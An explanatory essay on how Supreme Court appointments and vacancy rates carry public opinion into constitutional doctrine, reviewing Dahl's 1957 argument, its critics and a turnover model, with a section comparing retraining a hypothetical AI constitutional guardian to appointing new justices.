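# Judicial turnover and public opinion: how new appointments move constitutional doctrine, and whether retraining an AI guardian could do the same

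## Courts, majorities and the idea of an AI constitutional guardian

Judicial review is the power of a court to set aside a law or an official act because it conflicts with a constitution. In the United States, the Supreme Court makes the final decision. Its nine justices are not elected and may serve for life. The Court's reading of the Constitution has changed greatly over two centuries, and political scientists have debated since the 1950s how much of that change comes from the gradual replacement of justices. The debate is also relevant to an AI system that enforced a constitution. Such a system would not age or retire, so somebody would have to decide whether and when to change it.

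### Judicial review and doctrine

The US Constitution does not explicitly mention judicial review. Its framers considered and rejected a council of the president and federal judges that would rule on constitutional questions. The Court first struck down part of an act of Congress in 1803, in a case that began with a petty dispute, which the Federal Judicial Center's *Marbury v. Madison* (2020) describes. After losing the election of 1800, President John Adams signed a commission making William Marbury a justice of the peace, but nobody delivered it. The next administration refused to hand it over, and Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order delivery. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that Marbury had a right to the commission. But he ruled that the part of the statute letting Marbury bring his request directly to the Supreme Court was void, because it gave the Court a power that the Constitution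 withheld.

The reasoning is that a written constitution limits the legislature, and those limits mean nothing if the legislature may cross them at will. Judges have to work out what the law is in order to decide a case, so if a statute contradicts the constitution, they must apply the constitution as the higher law. Alexander Hamilton had argued much the same in 1788 in *Federalist* no. 78, an essay urging ratification. The argument doesn't settle whose reading should win when Congress and the judges both have a reasonable one. The legal scholar James Bradley Thayer proposed in 1893 that courts should override the legislature only where its error is clear, but American judges have often overridden it in less clear cases.

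The important phrases in the US Constitution are loose, which leaves judges room to interpret them. The political scientist Robert Dahl observed in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957) that the disputes that reach the Supreme Court are usually ones where the wording is vague, precedent points both ways and competent lawyers disagree. Courts settle them by developing constitutional doctrine, the rules and tests that their decisions attach to the text. In 1788 an opponent of ratification who wrote as Brutus predicted that judges would have to adopt some principles to reason from, and that once these became "fixed, by a course of decisions", the legislature would measure its own powers by them.

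Doctrine can change while the text stays the same, as it did under the due process clauses between the mid-1930s and 1955. In the mid-1930s the Court struck down several of President Franklin Roosevelt's economic laws. The law professors Friedman and Lemos recount in *Dysfunction, Deference, and Judicial Review* that the justices stopped challenging economic legislation after Roosevelt had the chance to remake the Court, and that by 1955 they were upholding an economic regulation because a legislature could rationally connect it to a legitimate purpose.

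### How a seat changes hands

Under Article III of the Constitution, justices "shall hold their Offices during good Behaviour". Lewis (2021) writes in *Proposals to Modify Supreme Court Justices' Tenure* that, under the prevailing reading, Congress can remove a justice only by impeachment. It has never done so, although the House of Representatives once impeached a justice, whom the Senate acquitted. A seat therefore opens when a justice dies or chooses to leave. Justices who meet certain age and service requirements can retire on a salary for life, but many stay on, and it is fairly common for one to die in office.

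Hamilton defended life tenure by arguing that judges on temporary commissions would try to please whoever had the power to renew them, whether that was the president, the legislature or the people. Defenders today add that slow turnover keeps precedent stable. Critics answer that vacancies arrive at random, that some presidents get several and others none, and that justices can time their retirements so that a like-minded president picks the successor. The most common reform proposal would give each justice an eighteen-year term, staggered so that one seat opens every two years.

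When a seat opens, the president nominates a successor and the Senate approves or refuses. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Appointment Process* (2021) points out that this sharing of power has not changed in two centuries, though the details have. The parties now fight harder over nominees. The Senate no longer lets a minority of its members hold up a judicial nominee with a filibuster (extending debate to prevent a vote), so a bare majority can confirm almost anyone nominated by a president of its own party. A hostile majority can refuse to act at all, as in 2016, when a Republican Senate declined to take up Barack Obama's nominee, Merrick Garland, and left the seat for the next president, Donald Trump, to fill.

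Something similar may happen again. After the November 2026 elections, Stanton (2026) reported in *Samuel Alito's missed opportunity* that no seat had fallen vacant in Trump's second term and that Democrats would hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027. Some Republicans had hoped that Samuel Alito or Clarence Thomas, two of the older conservative justices, would retire before the elections, but neither did. Daniel Urman, a law professor whom Stanton interviewed, expected Democrats to deny any nominee a hearing if Alito left in mid-2027. That would leave eight justices, and a four-to-four tie lets the lower court's ruling stand. An election therefore changes the Court's membership only if a seat falls vacant and the president and Senate agree on a nominee.

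### The justice in the middle

Even a completed appointment may not change the Court's decisions. The nine justices decide by majority, so the median justice, with four colleagues to the left and four to the right, usually casts the deciding vote in a divided case.

The logic comes from the median voter theorem. Suppose the justices are placed on a line and each prefers the ruling closest to their own position. Any ruling to the left of the median justice's position loses a vote against that position, because the median justice and the four justices to the right all prefer the median. The same reasoning applies in reverse to any ruling to the right. Martin, Quinn and Epstein (2005), in *The Median Justice on the U.S. Supreme Court*, describe the theorem as central to research on the Court, from confirmation fights to case outcomes.

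Real justices do not line up so neatly, and some medians matter much more than others. *Super Medians* (Epstein and Jacobi, 2008) compares two of them. In the term that began in 2006, Anthony Kennedy was in the majority in all 24 cases decided five to four. Hugo Black, the median in the 1965 term, was in the majority in only five of ten. The paper attributes this difference mostly to the ideological distance between justices rather than personality. Kennedy's nearest neighbours on either side were far from him, so neither bloc could easily reach five votes without him. Black's neighbours were so close that one of them could supply the fifth vote instead.

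The same reasoning applies to new appointments. Number the justices 1 to 9 from left to right, so that the median sits at 5. If justice 9 leaves and the newcomer sits at 8, the median is still 5 and close cases come out as before. If the newcomer sits at 2, the justice at 4 becomes the median, and would still be the median if the newcomer sat further left. One replacement can therefore shift the Court a great deal when the justices in the middle are far apart, and hardly at all when they are close together. When Alito took Sandra Day O'Connor's seat in 2006, the change came near the middle. Greenhouse (2014), in *Law and Politics*, judged that two of the most contested later rulings, *Citizens United* on corporate election spending and the 2013 decision against a core part of the Voting Rights Act, would most likely have gone the other way had O'Connor stayed.

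### Bickel's difficulty

In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), the Yale law professor Alexander Bickel gave the problem of nine unelected justices striking down laws its standard name, the counter-majoritarian difficulty. Hamilton and Marshall had said that a court which strikes down a law enforces the people's will, as recorded in the Constitution, against the people's agents. Bickel replied that "the people" here is an abstraction. The living majority's elected representatives passed the law, and a court that voids it "exercises control, not in behalf of the prevailing majority, but against it" (quoted in The American Prospect, 2005). Bickel sought a role for judges that could justify overruling elected officials, and did not conclude that judicial review should end or that judges should follow opinion polls. He proposed that courts act as forums of principle, but few later scholars have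 thought that this solved the problem.

The countermajoritarian difficulty rests on a weak assumption, that elected officials represent the majority. Friedman and Lemos point out that they did so poorly even in Bickel's day. In the early 1960s, in all but five states, the largest congressional district had over 100,000 more inhabitants than the smallest. The Senate is less representative by design, since every state gets two seats whatever its population. Between 1990 and 2018, Republican candidates won more votes than Democrats in four of fifteen rounds of Senate elections, yet the party held a majority of seats after nine of the fifteen. A court that defies Congress may therefore be siding with most of the public. But the same distortion affects who becomes a justice, because the Senate confirms nominees.

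### Two routes from the public to the Court

Bickel's worry is also less serious if courts seldom stay far from public opinion for long. Dahl had made roughly this claim five years earlier, arguing that elected majorities keep choosing the judges. In this replacement channel, public opinion influences elections, the winners appoint new justices, and those justices vote differently from their predecessors. The other possibility is direct response, in which sitting justices change their votes as public opinion changes.

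Suppose a court of nine judges rules five to four that police may fly camera drones over private gardens without a warrant, and most people approve. Fifteen years later, two thirds of the public object.

In one version of what happens next, voters elect a president and a Senate majority who care about privacy. Two of the five justices who allowed the drone flights retire, and their successors vote to require a warrant. The count is now six to three in favour of a warrant, although no justice has changed their mind. In the other version, nobody retires, but two of the five change their minds about the drones, as their neighbours have, and the count is again six to three.

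Someone who compared only the rulings with the polls could not tell these histories apart, but they depend on different conditions. If the two retiring justices had been among the four dissenters, the replacement version would have left the old rule in place, with five votes still behind it. Voters also choose a president for many reasons, so a president who won on food prices and liked drones might have appointed justices content with the old rule, whatever the public thought about gardens. Direct response needs neither a well-placed vacancy nor a president who shares the public's view of the issue. It could come within a year and reverse as quickly.

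*Does the US Supreme Court Respond to Public Opinion?*, by Johnson and Strother, describes two theories of why sitting justices might follow public opinion. Their views may change with the times, as other people's do. Or they may act strategically, staying close to public opinion because the Court depends on others to carry out its rulings and they fear losing public confidence. Johnson and Strother call only the strategic kind "direct", since the first involves no intention to follow the public. For a comparison with machines, it is more useful to call both direct, because both would continue even if the Court's membership never changed. Whether either happens to any measurable extent is disputed.

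### A guardian that need not age

An AI constitutional guardian would be an AI system with authority to decide whether laws or official acts breach a constitution. Officials would have to obey its rulings. Software that finds precedents or drafts opinions for a human judge would not qualify, because the judge can ignore it. No AI system is known to hold such authority.

How such a system's views could change depends on how developers build it. A language model consists largely of a huge set of numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, a program has the model predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. The model learns grammar and facts this way, along with some of the moral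 and legal assumptions of the people who wrote the text, up to the date when the developer stopped collecting it.

Later training shapes how the model behaves. The developer writes a specification, which states the values and rules the model should follow. People or other models then rate the model's answers against the specification, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A guardian would apply the constitution as law, and a separate specification would govern how it reads the constitution, including how much weight it gives to precedent, to the original meaning of the words or to present-day consequences. Human judges disagree about these matters, so whoever wrote the specification would have some of the influence that a president has in choosing a nominee.

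When training ends, the developer usually freezes the weights, so the model does not learn from the cases it decides. Its answers can still vary, because different briefs can lead it to different conclusions and many systems include some randomness. A frozen guardian could even respond directly to a shift in public opinion if the parties presented evidence of it and the specification allowed that evidence to count. But the guardian's way of weighing such evidence was set in training and could not change while the weights stayed frozen.

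Changing how an AI guardian reads the constitution requires retraining, which means either training the existing model further or training a successor. Retraining partly resembles both ways a human court changes its views. A model that keeps its name and office while its weights change looks like a sitting judge who has changed their mind, but others make the change at a time they choose, as with an appointment. If a single model decides every case, there is also no median judge to shift one place at a time, so a successor that reads the constitution differently has the same effect as replacing all nine justices at once.

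Human courts change partly because judges leave. Age and death open seats on a timetable that no official controls, and each opening gives the president and Senate of the day a say in who fills it. An AI guardian need not age or die, so it would have no comparable natural turnover. Developers already replace their models often, and a successor can judge the same case differently, but someone has to order the retraining, choose the training text and decide whether to rewrite the specification. A guardian whose overseers can retrain it after an unwelcome ruling is about as independent as a judge they can dismiss, so Hamilton's objection to temporary commissions applies to whoever orders the retraining.

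## Dahl's 1957 argument and its critics

Dahl disputed a belief that supporters and critics of the Supreme Court often shared in the 1950s, that it protects minorities from national majorities. He argued that justices chosen by politicians would seldom defy those politicians for long, and then examined the federal laws the Court had struck down to see whether the Court or the politicians had won.

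### From elections to a friendly Court

Dahl judged the Court by whether it sided with the majority or the minority of people on a policy, which he called the majority criterion. A reasonably representative legislature can already give majorities what they want, so a court that merely agreed with them would add little. The usual defence of the Court therefore holds only if the Court backs minorities against majorities fairly often.

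Nobody can directly measure what the majority wanted for most of the Court's history, because reliable opinion polls are recent and voters' choice of candidate is only a rough guide to the policies they wanted. Dahl instead used the lawmaking majority, which he defined as a majority of those voting in the House and in the Senate, together with the president. Every federal law that the Court strikes down once had roughly that much support. Dahl argued that the available polls showed Congress was not markedly out of line with public opinion, but he admitted that the grounds for using this substitute were "somewhat uncertain". They were probably weaker than he admitted, because districts were unequal at the time and the Senate overrepresents small states.

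The rest of the argument is about appointments. A new justice had joined the Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to name about two in a four-year term, and two terms would almost certainly be enough to tip a normally divided Court. Presidents seldom pick people hostile to their policies, and the Senate would be unlikely to confirm someone flagrantly at odds with its majority. Presidents and senators had little need to guess at a nominee's views, since most justices had been in public life and had taken sides on the big questions of the day. Dahl concluded that the views dominant on the Court are "never for long out of line" with those of lawmaking majorities, and that the Court would hold out against a major policy for a few years at most.

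An obvious and recent counterexample was that the Court had struck down much of Franklin Roosevelt's early New Deal, his programme of economic recovery and reform. Dahl put this down to bad luck. Roosevelt waited four years for his first vacancy, and the odds against so long a wait were about four to one. Dahl thought that with average luck, Roosevelt would have avoided the conflict with the Court.

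Dahl also had a theory of why the Court should keep agreeing with lawmakers. Long-lived alliances dominate American national politics, among them the Jeffersonians, the Jacksonians, the Republicans after the Civil War and the New Deal Democrats. Each breaks with past policy, fights to establish itself, consolidates and eventually falls apart. The Court is part of the dominant alliance, except during short transitions when an old one is collapsing and a new one is still taking over. Like a powerful committee chairman in Congress, it can influence the timing and details of a policy but can't normally kill one that the alliance's other leaders agree on.

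### What happened to 38 laws

Dahl counted 86 provisions of federal law that the Court had struck down, in 78 cases over 167 years. If he was right, the rulings that lasted should have been those against majorities that had dissolved, were fragile or cared little about the policy. About half of the decisions came more than four years after the law passed, when the majority behind it might well have gone. Dahl concentrated on the 38 cases in which the Court acted within four years. He sorted them by whether the policy was major for the lawmakers, and looked at what Congress did next.

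| What Congress did after the ruling | Major policy | Minor policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed the policy result | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| Nothing | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Other or unclear | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 15 | 38 |

Congress got its way in 17 of the 23 major cases and did not simply give up in any of them. Of the remaining six, two involved laws punishing supporters of the Confederacy, whose Radical Republican backers were losing power. Another involved the New Deal's industrial codes, which were due to expire within three weeks. According to Dahl, Roosevelt's advisers were relieved to lose them.

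Dahl's division of laws into major and minor is open to question. Funston (1975), in *The Supreme Court and Critical Elections*, declined to use it because he thought Dahl had not defined it soundly, though he hoped later scholars would do better. The distinction would be circular if a law counted as major because Congress fought for it, since Congress would then have fought for the major laws by definition. But Dahl had some independent support for his labels. Leaving the New Deal aside, the Court struck down 15 major policies, 11 of them within two years, and 11 minor ones, only 2 of them that quickly. People seem to have challenged the important laws sooner, as one would expect if the labels meant something.

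A more serious problem is that Dahl counted a reversal whenever lawmakers eventually got the policy result, even if the Court never took back its reading of the Constitution, so his 17 reversals don't establish how the lawmakers won. Of the ten reversals outside the New Deal, four took less than a year, which leaves little time for new justices to make the difference. The other six came out of three long disputes, and in two of those lawmakers used methods that don't require new justices. Congress rewrote its workers' compensation law for longshoremen, passing it three times before the Court accepted it in 1932, and the income tax that the Court rejected in 1895 came back through a constitutional amendment in 1913.

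Epstein, Knight and Martin (2001), in *The Supreme Court as a Strategic National Policy Maker*, accept Dahl's finding but dispute his explanation. Dahl assumed that justices vote their sincere views, which happen to match those of the politicians who appointed them. Epstein, Knight and Martin argue that justices anticipate how the elected branches will respond. Congress and the president can undo or obstruct a ruling they dislike, so a justice who wants lasting influence on the law has reason to stay within what they will tolerate. Either process would keep the Court close to the lawmakers, but the effects should differ when the elected branches change hands and the bench does not. Strategic justices would adjust straight away, while sincere ones would keep voting as before until successors outvoted them.

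### Child labor, 1916 to 1941

The third quarrel was over child labor, and Dahl regarded it as the most effective battle the Court had ever fought against lawmakers. In 1916 Congress used its power over interstate commerce to ban the products of child labor from trade between the states. The Court struck the law down in 1918, in *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, by five votes to four. Congress responded at once with a tax on employers of children, which the Court struck down in 1922. Congress then proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, which made quick early progress in the state legislatures until resistance stopped it. Congress did not pass another ban until 1938, under Roosevelt. The Court upheld it in 1941, when Roosevelt had appointed five of the nine justices.

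Dahl acknowledged that in a very small number of important cases the Court had delayed a policy by up to 25 years. A delay that long is hard to reconcile with "a few years at most".

Dahl again blamed luck. President Woodrow Wilson had only three appointments in eight years and, from a policy point of view, wasted one of them on James McReynolds, who voted with the majority in 1918. Had McReynolds voted the other way, the law would have survived. But this bad luck differed from Roosevelt's, because Wilson had a vacancy and filled it with someone who voted against one of his main reforms. Compton (2020), in *The Cradle of the Countermajoritarian Difficulty*, argues that presidents in this period did not screen nominees for ideology in any consistent way. Wilson also appointed Louis Brandeis, who dissented in 1918. Theodore Roosevelt had appointed William Day, who wrote the majority opinion,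 and Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the dissent. Dahl's premise that presidents choose allies was therefore much weaker for those years than he made it sound, and regular vacancies would not have solved that problem.

### Does such a court protect anyone?

If Dahl is right, the Court will not protect minorities from majorities, because those majorities keep filling its seats. Dahl largely accepted this conclusion. He thought it unrealistic to expect justices, who are recruited from the political elite, to hold ideas of justice very different from the rest of that elite's for long, and he argued that the Court's record supported this view.

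As of 1957 the Court had never struck down a federal law under the First Amendment, which protects speech, religion, the press and assembly. Dahl found fewer than ten cases in which it had used the Fourth to Seventh Amendments, which mostly concern searches and trials, to defend fairly basic liberties against Congress. He thought the Court and the lawmakers were never far apart in those cases. By contrast, he counted about fifteen cases in which the Court had used constitutional rights to protect a privileged group at the expense of a weaker one. It had sided with slaveholders against slaves, white people against Black people, and property owners against wage earners. The Court had kept up long disputes with Congress, including one over child labour, but Dahl doubted that many modern readers would recognise a natural right to employ children in mills and mines.

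School desegregation was harder for Dahl to explain, because in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) the Court ruled that states could not segregate public schools by race, although Congress had passed no such law. Dahl argued that when a governing coalition is unstable on a key policy, the Court can step in, at great risk to its own standing, and may succeed if its ruling fits norms that are widespread among political leaders. Those norms may be too weak to produce a majority for a law but strong enough to defeat any serious attack on the Court. On this view, much of the national leadership supported the justices in *Brown*, even though Congress could not have passed the same policy.

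This suggests a partial answer to the objection. Black pupils in the segregated South faced a local majority, and a court attached to national politics could help them against it. *Mastering the Cases and Delineating the Role of the Supreme Court* (Levinson, 2020) quotes Holmes's remark that the country would survive if the Court lost its power over acts of Congress, but that the Union would be in danger if it lost its power over state laws. But such a court can do little for people whom the national coalition itself mistreats or has agreed to ignore. When the Court struck down federal civil rights protections in 1883, Southern Black citizens had nowhere else in national politics to turn for a long time.

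Dahl counted only federal provisions and set federalism aside as a "ticklish question," so he never tested the Court's treatment of state laws. Casper (1976), in *The Supreme Court and National Policy Making*, objected that this left out much of what the Court does. Its rulings on state and local practices had forced states to redraw legislative districts, ended official prayers in public schools and rewritten the rules of criminal procedure. Casper also pointed to statutory cases, where the Court changes policy by interpreting a law without ruling it unconstitutional. In 1965, for example, it read the religious exemption from the military draft broadly enough to cover objectors without a conventional belief in God.

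Decisions after 1957 also weakened Dahl's argument. Casper counted 28 cases between 1958 and 1974 in which the Court struck down federal legislation, about three and a half times the yearly rate in Dahl's data. In 1965 the Court struck down a law on First Amendment grounds because it let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. In 1973 it struck down rules that gave servicewomen worse family benefits than servicemen. Dahl's bleak summary of the Court's record on minorities was accurate when he wrote it, but the pattern did not continue in later decades.

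Casper's evidence mostly undermines Dahl's choice of what to measure, and doesn't show that appointments fail to carry a coalition's views onto the Court. Funston had left state laws out of his own study a year earlier, arguing that rulings on them can't show anything about the Court's relation to majority rule, since a national majority may dislike a state law as much as the justices do. This defends Dahl well on segregation, which was concentrated in one region, but less well on unequal districts and school prayer, which were common across much of the country. Dahl also expected the Court to win against majorities that had weakened, and some of the later federal cases fit that expectation better than they first appear to. In 1964 the Court struck down a ban on passports for Communist Party members that Congress had passed in 1950, at the height of a panic that had since faded.

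### Conflict during realignments

Dahl had shown that the Court seldom succeeds in blocking a current majority. Funston wanted to strengthen Dahl's theory by arguing that the Court seldom even tries, because the same politics produces both the justices and the majority. He expected exceptions during realignments, when large groups of voters permanently change parties while justices appointed by the old coalition are still sitting.

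He identified four realignment periods between 1801 and 1969, including 1888 to 1896 and 1928 to 1936, and compared how many federal laws the Court struck down per year during and outside them. The rate for all laws was 1.20 times as high during realignments. For laws less than about four years old, it was 3.10 times as high, which looks like strong support.

Canon and Ulmer (1976) found a counting error in Funston's paper and published a dissent under the same title, *The Supreme Court and Critical Elections*. Funston had treated each period as eight years long but counted cases from nine, because he included both the first and the last year. Correcting this lowers the ratios to 1.05 and 2.60. The Court was therefore hardly more active overall during realignments, though it still struck down recent laws much more often.

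Even the surviving result depends heavily on one episode. Funston admitted that most of the cases in his four critical periods came from 1928 to 1936. He replied that the 1930s were less exceptional than they appear from the raw numbers, because Congress was passing far more laws by then, which gave the Court more chances to strike them down. But if the increase in new laws explains part of the conflict, realignment explains less of it. The New Deal clash fits the theory well, though there is little evidence here that the theory holds generally.

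### When politicians want the Court to decide

Dahl and Funston both assumed that there is usually a lawmaking majority with a position for the Court to support or oppose. Graber (1993), in *The Nonmajoritarian Difficulty*, argues that many of the most famous rulings came about because no such majority existed. Some issues divide a party. New Deal Democrats, for example, included both Southern segregationists and Northern liberals who detested segregation. The leaders of such a party want to keep the issue out of elections, so they find it convenient to let a court decide it. They avoid the blame for the decision, and they may get a policy they privately favour but dare not vote for.

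Graber's main example is *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857). Dred Scott, an enslaved man who had lived on free soil, sued for his freedom. The Court ruled against him and held that Congress could not ban slavery in the federal territories. Dahl had cited the decision as the sort of disaster that follows when the Court makes policy without agreement in its coalition. Graber shows that politicians had been asking for a ruling for years. Both major parties of the time had been built to keep slavery out of national elections, and the land taken in the Mexican War made that almost impossible. In 1848 a Senate committee proposed leaving slavery in the new territories to the federal courts. Congress wrote special rights of appeal to the Supreme Court into the Compromise of 1850 and the Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854, and one senator remarked that Congress had "enacted not a law but a lawsuit". James Buchanan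 promised in his inaugural address to accept the Court's decision cheerfully, whatever it was, though he already knew the outcome and had urged at least one Northern justice to join the majority.

Graber finds milder versions elsewhere. In 1890 Congress could not agree on how far to regulate monopolies, so it passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in very vague language and left the justices to work out what it meant. After *Roe v. Wade* established a right to abortion in 1973, many elected officials tried to keep the issue in the courts to avoid taking a side.

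We can't tell from three case studies how common this is, and Graber chose prominent ones that suit his argument. Dahl could fairly reply that his account of *Brown* already allowed for divided coalitions. But he treated them as an exception, whereas Graber thinks most of the Court's independent policymaking happens this way. Graber accepts that appointments matter, and he expects the Court's decisions to reflect the views of the presidential or elite wing of the coalition, partly because voters pay little attention to judicial nominations and presidents can use them quietly. If he is right, appointments carry the opinions of the people who pick judges into the Court's decisions, and on an issue that splits their party, those opinions may differ from what most of its voters think.

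### Whittington's recount

Dahl examined only laws that the Court struck down. If half of all challenged laws were more than four years old, half of those struck down would be that old too, even if the justices ignored a law's age. Testing whether the Court is less likely to strike down laws passed by recent majorities also requires data on the laws it upheld.

The political scientist Keith Whittington collected both for *Repugnant Laws* (2019). According to his totals, as reported by Levinson, the Court had reviewed the constitutionality of federal laws in 1,308 cases up to the spring of 2018. It upheld the law in 963 and struck it down or limited it in 345, roughly one in four. The 345 is much larger than Dahl's 78 partly because it covers another six decades. Whittington also included rulings that older lists missed, since judges often narrow a law to avoid a constitutional conflict without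 declaring it void.

Lindquist (2023), reviewing *Repugnant Laws*, reports no clear evidence that the Court strikes down older laws more readily than newer ones, which counts against Dahl's prediction about timing. Whittington also found that justices had "often bitten the hand of the party that placed them on the bench" (quoted by Compton). Yet the Court has worked within dominant coalitions more often than against them. These findings can be reconciled if a coalition doesn't want everything it enacts. Some members vote for a bill out of loyalty, or in exchange for help with a bill they care about more, and don't mind much if the Court strikes it down. According to a summary of the book on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2019), political leaders sometimes even encourage such rulings because they benefit from them.

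Child labor is a hard case for this explanation. Whittington argues that the Court did not really defy a majority in 1918 or 1922, because many people doubted that the laws were constitutional, Southern manufacturers saw them as a favour to Northern competitors, and neither ruling did a president much harm. Compton finds this unconvincing, and a federal ban does seem to have had the support of a national majority. Both major parties had endorsed one in their platforms by 1916. Only twelve senators voted against the law, ten from the South and two from Pennsylvania, and 28 states eventually ratified the amendment that would have overridden the Court.

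Compton also looks for rulings that should have gone the other way if, as Whittington says, the justices struck down laws when it was politically safe. In 1904 the Court upheld a tax on margarine that had divided the Republicans and that dozens of prominent party members considered unconstitutional. In 1917 it upheld a ban on shipping liquor into states that prohibited it, although President William Howard Taft had vetoed the bill on constitutional grounds and seven of the justices were Republican appointees. Striking down either law would have been fairly safe. These are only a few cases from one period, but they suggest that a coalition's unity does not predict very well how its laws will fare in court.

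Whittington's recount does not fill the gap Casper identified, because it leaves out state laws. Nor does it refute the appointment mechanism, which Whittington himself still accepts. In *The Supreme Court as a Symbol in the Culture War* (2021), he writes that regular appointments bring in justices who share the outlook of winning coalitions, so the Court comes to agree with a majority that lasts long enough. He adds that a shared outlook still leaves justices plenty of room to decide independently. The mechanism depends on regular vacancies, without which even a durable majority could wait a long time for its justices.

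## How often seats fall vacant and how fast a majority can change

Dahl's mechanism works only if seats open often enough for a coalition to remake the Court before the coalition breaks up. In 1957 he had good reason to think they did. Justices now stay much longer, so turnover is slower.

### Longer tenures and fewer vacancies

To see how long presidents wait, Dahl reported the share of gaps between successive appointments that lasted at least a given number of years. He left out the six justices appointed in 1789.

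| Length of the gap | Share of gaps at least this long |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 79% |
| 2 years | 45% |
| 3 years | 27% |
| 4 years | 18% |
| 5 years | 10% |
| 6 years | 3% |
| 12 years | 1% |

The figures are slightly rough because Dahl's source gave only the year of each appointment. Nearly three quarters of the gaps between appointments were under three years. Only 18% lasted four years or more, so Dahl put the odds against Roosevelt's long wait at roughly four to one. The single 12-year gap ran from 1811 to 1823.

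Calabresi and Lindgren's *Term Limits for the Supreme Court* (2006) calculated that justices served an average of 14.9 years up to 1970, while those who left between then and early 2006 had served 26.1. SCOTUSblog's *Life Tenure, Term Limits, and Supreme Court Justices* pointed out that nearly every argument for ending life tenure relies on this comparison. The later average covers only twelve people, but it holds up fairly well. Without William O. Douglas, whose 36 years are the record, it falls only to about 25, and more recent departures have raised it. Hilbink's *Life Tenure for U.S. Supreme Court Justices Is a Global Oddity* (2024) puts the average since 1993 at 28 years, more than twice as long as in most comparable democracies.

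On a court of nine, the average gap between vacancies is the average tenure divided by nine. Dahl's gap of 22 months implies a tenure of 16.5 years, which is a little above 14.9 partly because the Court had fewer than nine seats for much of its early history. A tenure of 26 years implies a gap of 35 months. The record is close to that, since eighteen justices left between 1971 and 2022, an average of one every 37 months from 1971 through 2026.

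Vacancies also bunch together. No seat opened between August 1994 and the middle of 2005, the second-longest gap in the Court's history by Calabresi and Lindgren's count. George W. Bush, elected in 2000, served a full term without appointing a justice.

### How long a coalition has to wait

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, uses these rates to estimate the lag between a lasting change in elected politics and the matching change on the Court. Suppose a new coalition faces six hostile justices and three friendly ones. It fills every vacancy, and its appointees always vote with it. Each justice is equally likely to leave at any moment, regardless of age or who is president.

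The coalition needs two of the hostile six to leave. If the average tenure is T years, one of the six leaves after T/6 years on average, and one of the remaining five after another T/5. Departures among the friendly justices change nothing, because the coalition replaces them with more of its own. The average wait is therefore

T/6 + T/5 = 11T/30.

That is about 6 years at Dahl's rate (T = 16.5), about 9.5 years when T is 26, and slightly over 10 years at Hilbink's 28. On a court divided five to four, the majority changes after only one hostile departure, which takes 3.3 years at Dahl's rate and 5.2 years when T is 26.

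The wait varies a lot around these averages. In the same model, the chance that the coalition has flipped the majority on a 6–3 court within t years is 1 − 6e^(−5t/T) + 5e^(−6t/T), which gives the following results.

| Years of unbroken control | Chance of a new majority, average tenure 16.5 years | Chance of a new majority, average tenure 26 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 7% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% |
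| 8 | 74% | 50% |
| 12 | 91% | 72% |
| 16 | 97% | 85% |

Dahl said that a president was almost certain to tip a normally divided Court within two terms. That is about right for a 5–4 court at the old vacancy rate, where the model gives a 91% chance, but the chance is only even for a 6–3 court at the modern rate. Since 1953, a party has held the White House for more than eight years in a row only once, when the Republicans held it from 1981 to 1993.

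The lag is useful because it filters out short-lived majorities. A party that wins full control of government in one election and loses it two years later has hardly any chance of changing the majority on a 6–3 court, while a coalition that lasts sixteen years probably will. This fits Dahl's expectation that the Court can block a short-lived majority but not a lasting one.

But the filter also depends heavily on luck. At the modern rate, a president can expect 1.4 vacancies in four years. About one president in four would get none, and about one in six would get three or more. Jimmy Carter got none. Donald Trump filled three seats in his first term, including the one the Senate had kept from Merrick Garland. The lag also continues after a coalition loses power, because its justices stay on, so a court that resists a short-lived majority may be doing so on behalf of an older majority that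 no longer exists.

No seat has fallen vacant since Stephen Breyer retired in June 2022, a gap of four years and five months by the start of December 2026. If departures were random, the chance of so long a gap after any given vacancy would be about 9% at Dahl's rate and 22% at the modern one. A gap this long would have been quite unusual for most of the Court's history but isn't now. At the modern rate, the chance that the current gap will continue until the next presidential inauguration, in January 2029, is nearly one in two. It would then exceed the gap of about six years that Calabresi and Lindgren ranked third.

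### Crossing the middle

Many vacancies don't help a coalition, because a replacement moves the median only if the new judge is on the other side of the middle from the one who left. In the model above, a coalition needs 3.3 vacancies on average to get two that help it. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel analysed appointments in 2007 as a contest over moving the median.

Barack Obama's first two appointees, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, left the balance unchanged because both replaced members of the liberal bloc, according to Cameron and Kastellec (2025) in *The Supreme Court*. His third nominee would have replaced Antonin Scalia, a conservative, and created the first liberal majority since 1968, which is a large part of why the Senate fought so hard over the nomination. In 2020, Amy Coney Barrett, a conservative, replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal, and the median moved right,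 to Brett Kavanaugh. Arthur Goldberg's appointment alone had moved the median sharply left in 1962.

Even replacing a justice with one from the other side of the ideological middle can have little effect if the majority is large. The *MSC Simulator*, an online tool that projects the Court's future membership, gives each justice an ideology score based on newspapers, with conservatives above zero and liberals below. The three Democratic appointees are close to −0.3. The six Republican appointees range from 0.45 for Barrett to 0.67 for Kavanaugh, and the Court's median justice is Clarence Thomas, at 0.54.

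If a liberal replaced Samuel Alito, Barrett would become the median justice, and the median would move by only 0.09. If a liberal then replaced a second conservative, the median would drop from Barrett to a liberal at about −0.3, roughly eight times as far as the first move. If Barrett were the first to leave, the median would not move, since Thomas would still rank fifth. Scores based on the justices' votes rank the conservatives differently, but Cameron and Kastellec also find nobody in the moderate range between the blocs. A coalition trying to change this Court's majority would therefore see the median move little for years and then move very far.

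### Retiring under a friendly president

In the model, justices leave without regard to who will replace them, but many do care and have a reason to stay under an unfriendly president. If half of all departures are retirements that justices would postpone for this reason, the coalition gets vacancies at half the rate, and the average wait for a 6–3 court doubles from 9.5 to about 19 years. This somewhat overstates the delay, because justices who postpone retirement become more likely to die in office as they age.

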